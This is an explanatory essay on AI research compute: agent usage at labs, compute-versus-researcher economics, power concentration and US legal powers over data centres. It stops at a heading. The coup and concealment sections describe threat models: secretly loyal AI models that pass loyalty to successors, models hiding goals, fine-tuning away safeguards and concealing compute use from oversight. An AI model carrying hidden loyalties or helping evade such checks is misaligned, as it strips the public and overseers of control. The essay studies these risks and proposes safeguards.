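OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 percent or less. By September, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An agent-workday measures effort, which may produce nothing useful, although Kahn described the figure as three days of research output. More than half of the successful agent tasks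 that lasted four to eight hours still needed human help.

The top 10% of token users among OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 of tokens a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A junior research scientist there earns around $350,000 a year, or about $1,400 per working day. At customer prices, a heavy user's agents therefore cost five times a junior colleague's salary. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but a manager with a fixed budget now has to weigh spending on agents against hiring and experiments.

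Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and that about 30,000 agents were at work at a time. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. The number of agents is weak evidence of how much they achieved, because thousands may have been doing small tasks or waiting for experiments to finish.

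Large numbers of agents are also hard to manage. A project with only ten useful things to do at once gains nothing from an eleventh agent. Epoch AI expects the technology for dividing work among agents to matter much more once developers can run very large numbers of them.

Even if AI research is automated very quickly, AI agents may use a fairly small part of the research compute, with most of it going to the experiments and data they need. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years, projects that the leading company will use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers in 2027. Another 35 percent goes to their experiments and 20 percent to synthetic data.

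### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

If experiments are scarce, extra researchers may help by choosing them better, or they may just make the queue longer. Economists describe the possibilities with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function:

R = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *R* is research output, *K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is labour (human or AI), and *a* is the weight on compute. *ρ* determines how well one input can replace the other, and is usually converted into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits research output.

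Suppose *a* = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. The company then gets ten times as much labour but no more compute. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8. With σ = 0.5, the term 0.5/*L* shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, and output approaches a ceiling of 2.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
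|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If σ = 0.5 and a rival has twice as much compute for experiments, the rival's ceiling is 4, and the smaller company can't reach it however many agents it adds. If σ = 2, the smaller company can catch up by adding agents. But agents also need chips, so a large compute budget helps in both cases. The main effect of a low σ is that cleverer software can't make up for a shortage of chips.

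The value of 0.7 in the table comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that even this much complementarity would stop AI research from accelerating indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Factories are a doubtful guide because they can't redesign their machines, while researchers can sometimes replace a large experiment with a cleverer small one.

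In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared changes in the ratio of compute to staff with changes in relative prices.

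Whitfill and Wu first estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. But the best models grew enormously between 2014 and 2024, so a realistic experiment came to need far more compute. They then ran a second version that measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

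Each result is more than two standard errors from 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements, so either would be nearly conclusive on its own. Together they show that the answer depends heavily on how compute is defined. The second definition seems closer to how frontier research works, because a method that helps a tiny model may fail in a large one, but the data behind it are worse.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and their staff numbers didn't separate researchers from other employees. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but any change in it over the decade would distort the results. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, which uses training compute both to construct the ratio and to explain it. Whitfill and Wu warn that this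 estimate "could be badly wrong".

Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models how AI takes over research tasks but leaves the limits on experiments to future research.

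Cunningham and colleagues suggest two ways developers could produce better evidence. A company could give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask its managers how much faster they would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Researchers and compute are complements if doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot.

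They also avoid the problem of σ by asking more broadly whether AI systems already improve AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They measure a model's ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. From past data they estimate that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces about the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency. A 1 percent increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a full point requires an increase of about 15 percent (1/0.065). For the loop to sustain itself, each point gained must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent.

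Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to nothing in early 2025, and the index had risen by 16 points since then, so productivity grew by about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain per point is probably even further below the threshold, but they also think it is rising. A shortage of compute for experiments could lower it again, because better agents would add less if they had to wait for chips.

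### What can make up for a smaller budget?

The compute needed for a given ability falls every year as algorithms improve, but estimates of how fast differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues review one estimate of a 3-fold improvement a year for the first stage of training, and the highest estimate they review is 10-fold a year for the whole process. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's present ability in about two years at the slower rate, or one year at the faster. The leader will also have advanced by then, because it benefits from the same improvements.

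Better algorithms may widen the gap between large and small budgets. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency in the first stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. This may be partly because developers look for methods that suit the huge clusters they expect to have and neglect those that would help someone with few chips.

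Developers short of compute could compensate by attracting more skilled researchers, but frontier developers pay more. In Epoch AI's comparison, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Compute also attracts researchers. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "industry-leading levels of compute" as well as enormous salaries when recruiting for his new AI laboratory in 2025.

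A developer can also copy what others have discovered. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But copying doesn't eliminate the need for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, which had strong reasons to learn from the leaders, still spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs.

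Distillation probably helps more. A developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, so distillation would narrow the gap without closing it. A frontier developer can also keep its best model to itself so that others can't distil it.

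Open models, which anyone can download and run, are most useful to researchers who could never train a frontier model themselves. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Models small enough to run on a personal computer took longer, but less than a year, to match earlier frontier models. A university can study an open model's internals, retrain it and test its safeguards without the developer's permission.

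That access depends on a company having paid for the training and chosen to release the model. It also doesn't let a university test how a different training method would have worked at the same scale. Companies also change their minds about releasing models. Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed and offer open versions only later.

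## Could control of compute become power that nobody can check?

Rulers and company heads have always needed other people. A president needs soldiers who follow orders and workers who pay taxes, and a chief executive needs staff. Those people can refuse, strike, resign or call a journalist, which limits what anyone at the top can do. Several researchers argue that AI labour could remove this limit and leave whoever controls the compute with power that nobody can check. Their argument has four links:

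1. AI systems come to do the work for which rulers and firms now need people.
2. The amount of such work a group commands grows with its compute.
3. A few people can control that compute.
4. Those people stop depending on others, and so escape the checks that dependence imposed.

Each link between controlling compute and holding unchecked power needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about AI disasters in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They add that handing decisions to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment while people can realistically take those decisions back.

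### Coups with an AI workforce

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people could use AI to seize a country. They assume AI has become better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

With such AI, leaders could openly replace the people under them with systems that obey only the leaders. Suppose an army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order from the head of state that human soldiers would refuse. Managers at an AI company might argue that ethical limits would slow down the AI systems that do its engineering, and end up with a workforce that carries out any instruction that isn't illegal.

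A chief executive whose engineers are all AI systems could also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to the one after. If the company later supplied the armed forces, the executive might control weapons that had passed every security test. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought judged in April 2025 that this deception was easy to discover, and that planting it in a prominent model took too much technical work to escape notice.

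Exclusive access is the danger most closely tied to compute. A small group with sole access to the best AI could use it to hack military robots, design new weapons or outmanoeuvre its opponents. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as training costs rise. A developer that automates its own research might also pull far ahead, or a government might merge rival projects for security. Access could also narrow within each project. Companies may bar most employees from dangerous models and replace researchers with AI. Senior figures who influence how chips are divided may also direct more chips to their own projects.

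A small part of an army can also be enough for a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters mainly have to convince each unit that the others have already joined. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the rest stand aside. By the same logic, Davidson argues, a plotter who secretly controlled 10 percent of military AI systems could win if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis.

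Davidson finds mature democracies robust against military coups but less so against executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on the office. He cites Venezuela as a completed case and Hungary as a recent example of the process. Such leaders have needed a broad coalition of supporters and officials and have had to offer them an acceptable justification, but AI systems doing the officials' jobs would not need to be persuaded.

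### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tries to seize it. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't run without them. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI does the work instead, workers lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to produce what those workers want. A firm that keeps its staff may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

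Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Households in PJM's region already compete with data centres for power-plant capacity, though the companies bidding are still run by people.

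Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and share out the money would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

Drago and Laine build their 2025 essay series, The Intelligence Curse, around this loss of incentive. They compare governments that earn their money from AI to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government funded by AI gets little financial return from educating its citizens or supporting the unemployed, so they expect it to stop paying for either. Companies would have the same reason to stop investing in workers.

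Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) combines these routes in an invented scenario where AI company executives gain power without needing to stage a coup. The US government merges its AI projects under a council to stay ahead of China, and by 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president tries to block a merger that would put 60 percent of the compute for US AI systems under one company. The council's AI-generated economic models predict collapse, and the proposal to block it is quietly dropped.

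In a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that elections might continue in such a world without deciding much. AI systems run by large companies would influence who became a candidate, and the candidates would compete over handouts. She expects wealth and confusion to matter as well as outright seizures of power. Today even a billionaire has to find, persuade and organise workers, whereas AI labour can grow as fast as its owner can buy compute. If technology changed very quickly, or powerful people deliberately spread confusion, the public might not understand what was happening in time to resist.

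### Does the oil comparison hold?

The oil comparison adds historical evidence to an argument that is otherwise mostly about the future. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours rough figures for the share of state revenue that comes from oil: 30 percent in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a strong democracy. Its democracy may have been safe because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because it never depended on oil as heavily as the others. If the second explanation is right, AI that supplied nearly all of a government's revenue could endanger democracy even in Norway.

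These few cases can't settle which explanation is right. A country's oil share is also a poor guide to cause, because a badly governed country may fail to build other industries and come to depend on oil. Larger studies disagree with each other. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001, using data on 113 countries, that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian.

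Even if oil weakens democracy, AI might not have the same effect. An oil state sells mostly to foreigners, so its government can be rich while its citizens are poor. AI companies sell much of their output to households and businesses at home, which need income to buy it. The companies would depend less on those customers if AI-run businesses came to trade mainly with one another. AI could also be worse than oil for democracy, because it might replace the human soldiers, police and officials that oil states still need.

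The United States is far from depending on AI revenue. The federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, and OpenAI's entire annualised revenue for 2025 equalled about 0.4 percent of that.

Governments also have reasons besides economic usefulness to serve people. Pensioners and the unemployed can vote, and democracies spend heavily on them. Hadshar accepted this when 80,000 Hours raised it, but replied that most people don't live in democracies and that AI-written content could change what voters believe. Pensioners may also be a misleading example, because they have working relatives and most workers expect to retire. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when almost none of them work.

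### How much labour does compute buy?

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI worker, each working five times as many hours as a person. This assumes software that gets as much done per operation as the human brain. Estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously, but 10¹⁵ operations per second is a common middle figure. With that figure and 30 percent utilisation, the estimates of existing chips give:

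- OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 (1.743 million H100-equivalents): about 1 million copies
- All the AI chips then running (about 16 million H100-equivalents): about 9.5 million copies
- The world's chips at the end of 2030, if the total grows 2.6-fold a year: about 1.1 billion copies

On these assumptions, even the low end of Forethought's range would use nearly all the world's AI compute. But the argument doesn't depend on having billions of workers. A million AI copies, each working five times as many hours as a person, would do the work of 5 million people, and Hadshar notes that Amazon needs only 1.5 million people to run.

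No such software exists yet, and the agents that help with AI research still work under human supervision. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. More workers may also achieve little if they have to wait because few experiments can be run.

Compute can supply office work much more directly than it can supply physical force. Software can plan the occupation of a parliament, but soldiers or robots have to carry it out. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to below $1. Until such robots are capable and common, a company with a huge computing fleet would still need people to fight for it. A head of state already commands an army, so AI could help a government escape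 its checks sooner than it could help a company overthrow a government.

### What could a company head do unnoticed?

Suppose the head of OpenAI had secretly taken 1 percent of the company's AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 17,000 H100s. In 90 days at 16-bit precision, those chips could do about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, twice an outside estimate of the operations used to train GPT-4. With the brain-like software assumed above, they could instead run about 10,000 AI workers.

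The landlord might not notice, because the bill under a take-or-pay contract would stay the same and the landlord can't tell from the power draw which model the chips are running. The developer's own staff are more likely to ask questions, since they compete for the same chips. The executive might explain away 1 percent of the chips as a confidential project, but taking 20 percent would leave many teams short.

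Some dangerous steps may need far less compute. Fine-tuning gives a finished model a small amount of further training, and technical staff do it often. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks the developer's rules. An executive could therefore remove a model's safeguards without using enough chips to attract attention. Running the altered model on a large scale would take many more chips.

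Outsiders would have even less chance of noticing, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. Today an executive who wanted to hide a large project would need many employees to stay silent. If AI systems replaced those employees, fewer people could object to the project or report it.

### Competitors, the off switch and the state

Competition is one reason to doubt that any group could gain unchecked power. The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them, and several developers have models of similar quality. If one company's executives attempted a coup, its rivals could help the government resist. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous than several, but still sees a serious risk with several. Competition also does little to stop gradual disempowerment, since it pushes each firm to replace its workers.

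Hadshar lists other developments that could keep power dispersed. Automated AI research might fail to produce runaway progress, which would let slower developers catch up. Companies competing for customers might also keep selling their best models to the public.

Governments have a further advantage over companies, because data centres are large, immobile and dependent on a few power lines. A government that discovered a plot could cut the electricity, but officials would have to learn of the plot in time and be able to manage without the data centre. Stead and Hobbs warn in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that societies could come to depend on AI for essential functions. If hospitals and payment systems ran on one company's models, shutting down those models would hurt the public as well as the plotters.

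The off switch offers no protection when the government is the threat. A president who could cut off a company's electricity could also use the threat of a shutoff to demand its help. Forethought therefore opposes merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary. A merger could slow a dangerous race and protect models from theft, but it would remove the rival developers that might detect a secret loyalty in a model or supply the government's opponents with equally good AI.

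Spreading powerful AI widely has its own danger, because terrorists and hostile states could use it too. Forethought proposes different access for different abilities.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, under close monitoring, then others |
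| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and evaluation bodies |
| Strategy and political analysis | The public where possible, otherwise several independent groups, including all political parties |

The risk of a coup is highest when only one person has access to an AI model. Denying everyone access is safe only if nobody can get around the ban, since a single insider who did would be the only person able to use the model. Sharing the model doesn't equalise power if one group can run it on far more chips than everyone else.

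### Safeguards on internal compute

Forethought wants developers to disclose who uses their AI systems, for what purpose and with how much compute. For sensitive work such as AI research, developers would give the details to trusted outsiders and publish a redacted version.

Only partial records exist of who uses how much compute inside AI companies. Anthropic's share-sale documents divide its compute spending between research and customers, and OpenAI has published some figures on its agents' use of compute. These totals don't show which executive ordered which job. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report their largest training runs. Three months later, Forethought noted that no rule required companies to publish the abilities of models they used only internally. That September, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest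 developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't require a record of who used how much compute.

A second proposal would give legislators from all major parties, officials and auditors the same access to the most capable AI systems as the head of state and the developer's executives. If the developer withheld an ability from them, they would at least see records of how it was used. This would help a legislature question a president who relied on AI advice.

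Forethought also recommends requiring more approvers and a deeper review for large internal computing jobs than for small ones. Several OpenAI executives already help decide how to divide the company's chips, according to Brockman. But the chief executive is one of them and the others work under him, and they are choosing between projects, not checking for misuse. An approval rule could expose someone secretly using 1 percent of a fleet, though probably not a small fine-tuning job, so Forethought combines it with code review, usage logs and outside audits for hidden loyalties.

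A determined leader might abolish any of these rules. Forethought replies that some of them, such as the terms of a government contract, can't be changed without another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Approval rules will be easiest to establish while developers still need the employees who would enforce them.

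## What can a government seize, direct or forbid?

A government, unlike a landlord or rival, can order a data centre's owner to serve someone else first, buy the site against the owner's will, or ban some of the work done there. In the United States, these powers rest on different laws and have different limits. The broadest of these laws is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that industry could supply the armed forces.

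The Act now covers far more than weapons. Its definition of "national defense" includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Overview and Application of the Defense Production Act*. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

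### Orders and money under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Act lets the president give orders to private companies. A priority order puts the government ahead of a supplier's other customers, including those who signed earlier. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that federal agencies use these orders regularly, including for software and IT services. Title I also gives the president an allocation power to decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Presidents have rarely used it since, so courts have hardly tested its limits.

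A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but an executive could also go to prison for up to a year.

Title III lets the president expand the supply of essential goods through loans, loan guarantees and purchases. First, the president must normally issue a "determination" that the country needs the goods for its defence and that industry won't supply them in time.

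President Trump issued five determinations on 20 April 2026, two of which matter most for data centres. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on the electric grid lists transformers, transmission lines, substations and similar equipment as essential to national defence. A second determination, on large-scale energy infrastructure, covers nearly everything else a power project needs, including engineering, site preparation and permitting. In both, Trump authorised the Energy Secretary to buy equipment, promise future purchases and finance production, and waived the Act's usual conditions for such spending.

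Neither determination mentions chips or data centres. They didn't move any project up the grid connection queue or stop New York's governor from pausing new hyperscale data centres less than three months later.

They also came without new money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* noted that the most obvious source was what remained of $1 billion that Congress had approved in July 2025. By late October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Energy Department had announced up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The department expects the power lines, which account for about 8 percent of the total, to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity,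 less than a single 500-megawatt data centre needs.

Politics may have influenced the choice of projects. Roll Call noted that officials announced several of them beside Republican candidates who faced competitive elections weeks later.

### Could Title I reserve compute for the state?

The government has already used the Act on AI companies. An executive order once used Title VII, which covers gathering information, to require developers to report their largest training runs. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to go much further and use the Act to compel Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, which the company had refused to do.

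Rozenshtein argues that the legality of such an order depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Claude without its contractual restrictions could count as either. A Claude retrained to drop its safeguards looks much more like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let the government order one.

Compute fits Title I better than models do, because cloud companies already rent out chips by the hour. Suppose the Defense Department placed a priority order with a fully leased cloud company for 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the department would pay about $430 million. The company would have to fill this order before its other contracts, and an AI developer that lost its chips probably couldn't sue for breach. The Act protects companies from such claims when they obey an order, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Sable Offshore’s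 Federal Defense Falls Flat in Santa Barbara Court* (2026). Even a lease that neither side can cancel therefore gives a developer little protection against the federal government.

Under the Act's regulations, the cloud company could reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, or from a buyer who won't accept its normal terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override both objections.

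The president would need the allocation power to reserve a fixed share of all the country's AI chips. To use it in civilian markets, the Act requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its defence needs in another way without seriously disrupting the market. AI chips are scarce enough to make the first finding plausible. The second would be harder to defend if a few priority orders could supply everything the military needed. There is no public sign that the government has used either priority orders or the allocation power to take compute from a private customer.

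A president could also use the Act against AI companies' interests. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) cites an estimate that PJM's region has 55 percent of US capacity for titanium, half for aluminium and 31 percent for steel. Developers plan 48.5 GW of data centres in the same region, equal to about 30 percent of its peak demand in 2025. In a major war, a president might have good reason to put arms factories ahead of those data centres.

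### Can a federal order override a state?

States control most of the permits that a data centre and its power plant need, so the Act would be much more powerful if a federal order could override them. The best evidence on whether one can comes from a dispute over an oil pipeline in California.

In March 2026 the Energy Department used the Act to order Sable Offshore, an oil company, to restart pipelines idle since a 2015 spill. California's fire marshal had refused to approve the restart. In April a state judge, Donna Geck, ruled that Sable still had to obey state law. She saw no conflict, because the company could both carry out the federal order and obtain its state permits.

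A federal judge, Stephen Wilson, reached the opposite conclusion in August. He held that the order overrode any state law that conflicted with Sable's ability to operate the pipeline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026). He also ruled that California's parks department couldn't refuse Sable a four-mile easement through a state park, as the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026) reported. Wilson kept the state's safety requirements but assigned a federal agency to enforce them, and he fined Sable almost $1.5 million for breaking an earlier court-approved agreement.

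Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* predicts that the ruling will embolden the federal government but not settle the law. If higher courts agree with Wilson, a president could try to keep a gas plant running for a data centre after a state had ordered the plant to close. A federal order would help less with a new plant, because the developer would still have to build it.

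### Taking land for power lines

Eminent domain is the government's power to buy property without the owner's consent. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows this only for "public use" and with "just compensation", which normally means the market price. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that economic development can be a public use, even if a private company ends up with the land. Most states then tightened their own laws, so whether a city could take homes for a private data centre depends on the state.

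The more common conflict is over the infrastructure around a data centre. *70% of Americans don’t want data centers built nearby* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that landowners were being forced to sell property for it. State legislatures usually give the power of eminent domain to utilities, which can use it for a major line once the state's regulators have approved the project. For interstate gas pipelines, federal law gives the power to any company with a FERC certificate. The Supreme Court confirmed in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that such a company can even take state-owned land.

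Developers of interstate power lines have much less federal help. A bipartisan Senate bill would expand FERC's authority over those lines and make data centres pay the transmission costs of their demand, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

Landowners can fight a power line at several stages. They can tell state regulators that the line is unnecessary or should take another route. In court, they can argue that the utility lacks the legal authority to take their land or that the line has no public use. The public-use argument is weak against a line that strengthens the whole network, even if data centres created the need for it, but stronger against a short line to one private customer. Landowners can also contest the price, often before a jury.

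Landowners may have to let surveyors in before the state approves a power line. In Maryland, the energy company PSEG wants to build a 67-mile line that the grid operator PJM selected partly because of growing demand from data centres. In 2025 a federal judge let PSEG survey the land of owners who had refused it entry, although the state had not yet approved the line.

Compensation covers the landowner's loss, however much the developer gains. If a power line reduces the value of a farm from $1 million to $850,000, the owner receives $150,000, even if the line will supply a data centre whose annual revenue is $5 billion. Without eminent domain, the last owner on the route could demand millions, which is another form of the hold-up problem.

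### Seizing chips and banning their use

The president has less authority to seize a data centre than to order work from it. Title II of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* covered the power to "requisition and condemn", but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories that make goods, and it may not cover computing services.

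Congress could pass a new law authorising the government to seize AI chips, but the government would have to pay for them. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that the duty to pay applies to movable goods as well as land.

Banning a use of the chips would usually cost the government much less. But courts can treat a regulation that goes too far as a taking and require compensation. Under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), they consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

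Suppose Congress banned training runs above a certain size, and the value of one company's chips fell from $10 billion to $7 billion. The company could still use them to serve customers, so it would probably get no compensation. Owners have lost cases over proportionally much larger drops in value. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, according to the owner, had cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

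If a regulation leaves land with no economic use, the government normally has to pay the owner. Chip owners have weaker protection because chips are movable property. The Supreme Court established the rule for land in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), and noted in the same case that owners of movable property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless.

The main obstacle to a ban is therefore political. Congress has not given the president a general power to forbid large training runs inside the country, although export controls restrict where companies may send advanced chips.

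### Montana's right to compute

States can protect owners more strongly than the Constitution does. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, any government action that restricts people's ability to privately own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This resembles strict scrutiny, the toughest test US courts apply to laws.

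If a Montana city banned all data centres above 50 megawatts because of the noise from their cooling systems, it would have to show that a noise limit wouldn't work. Under ordinary US zoning law, it would usually need only a reasonable basis for the ban.

The Act leaves many questions open. It lists preventing nuisances from data centres among the compelling interests, but a court would still have to decide how far a city could go to prevent one. It isn't clear whether an ordinary zoning rule counts as a restriction on computing. The phrase "lawful purposes" might also let a legislature make a particular kind of training unlawful and then argue that the Act no longer protected it.

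Owners also can't use the Act to demand a grid connection. Montana's legislature can repeal it, and it offers no defence against a valid federal order.

### When the government owns the land or the shares

A government has more control over a data centre on its own land. Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025) directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer federal sites to large data-centre projects, and the Defense Department to lease out land on military bases. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites that month, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

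As landlord, the government can write conditions into the lease, such as security rules or a share of the compute for its own use. By law, a military lease must also let the department revoke it at any time, unless the department finds that omitting this term would serve national defence or the public interest. Lenders would be reluctant to finance a multibillion-dollar building if the lease could be revoked at any time. The developer also needs a power supply, which federal land doesn't guarantee.

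The government has also bought shares in companies, but how much control it gets depends on the terms. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid. It got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from doing so.

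Two months later, the government reached a deal with the owners of Westinghouse, which designs nuclear reactors. If the government arranges at least $80 billion of new reactors, it will receive a fifth of what Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. Under certain conditions, it can also require Westinghouse to sell shares to the public. These terms give the government money and some influence over who owns the company, but no say in which customers get electricity from the reactors.

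A single share can give a government more control than a much larger stake. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received one "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. The government's stake in Intel gives it no such right. A golden share in a cloud company could include a veto over who rents the company's chips.

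### Nvidia and informal pressure

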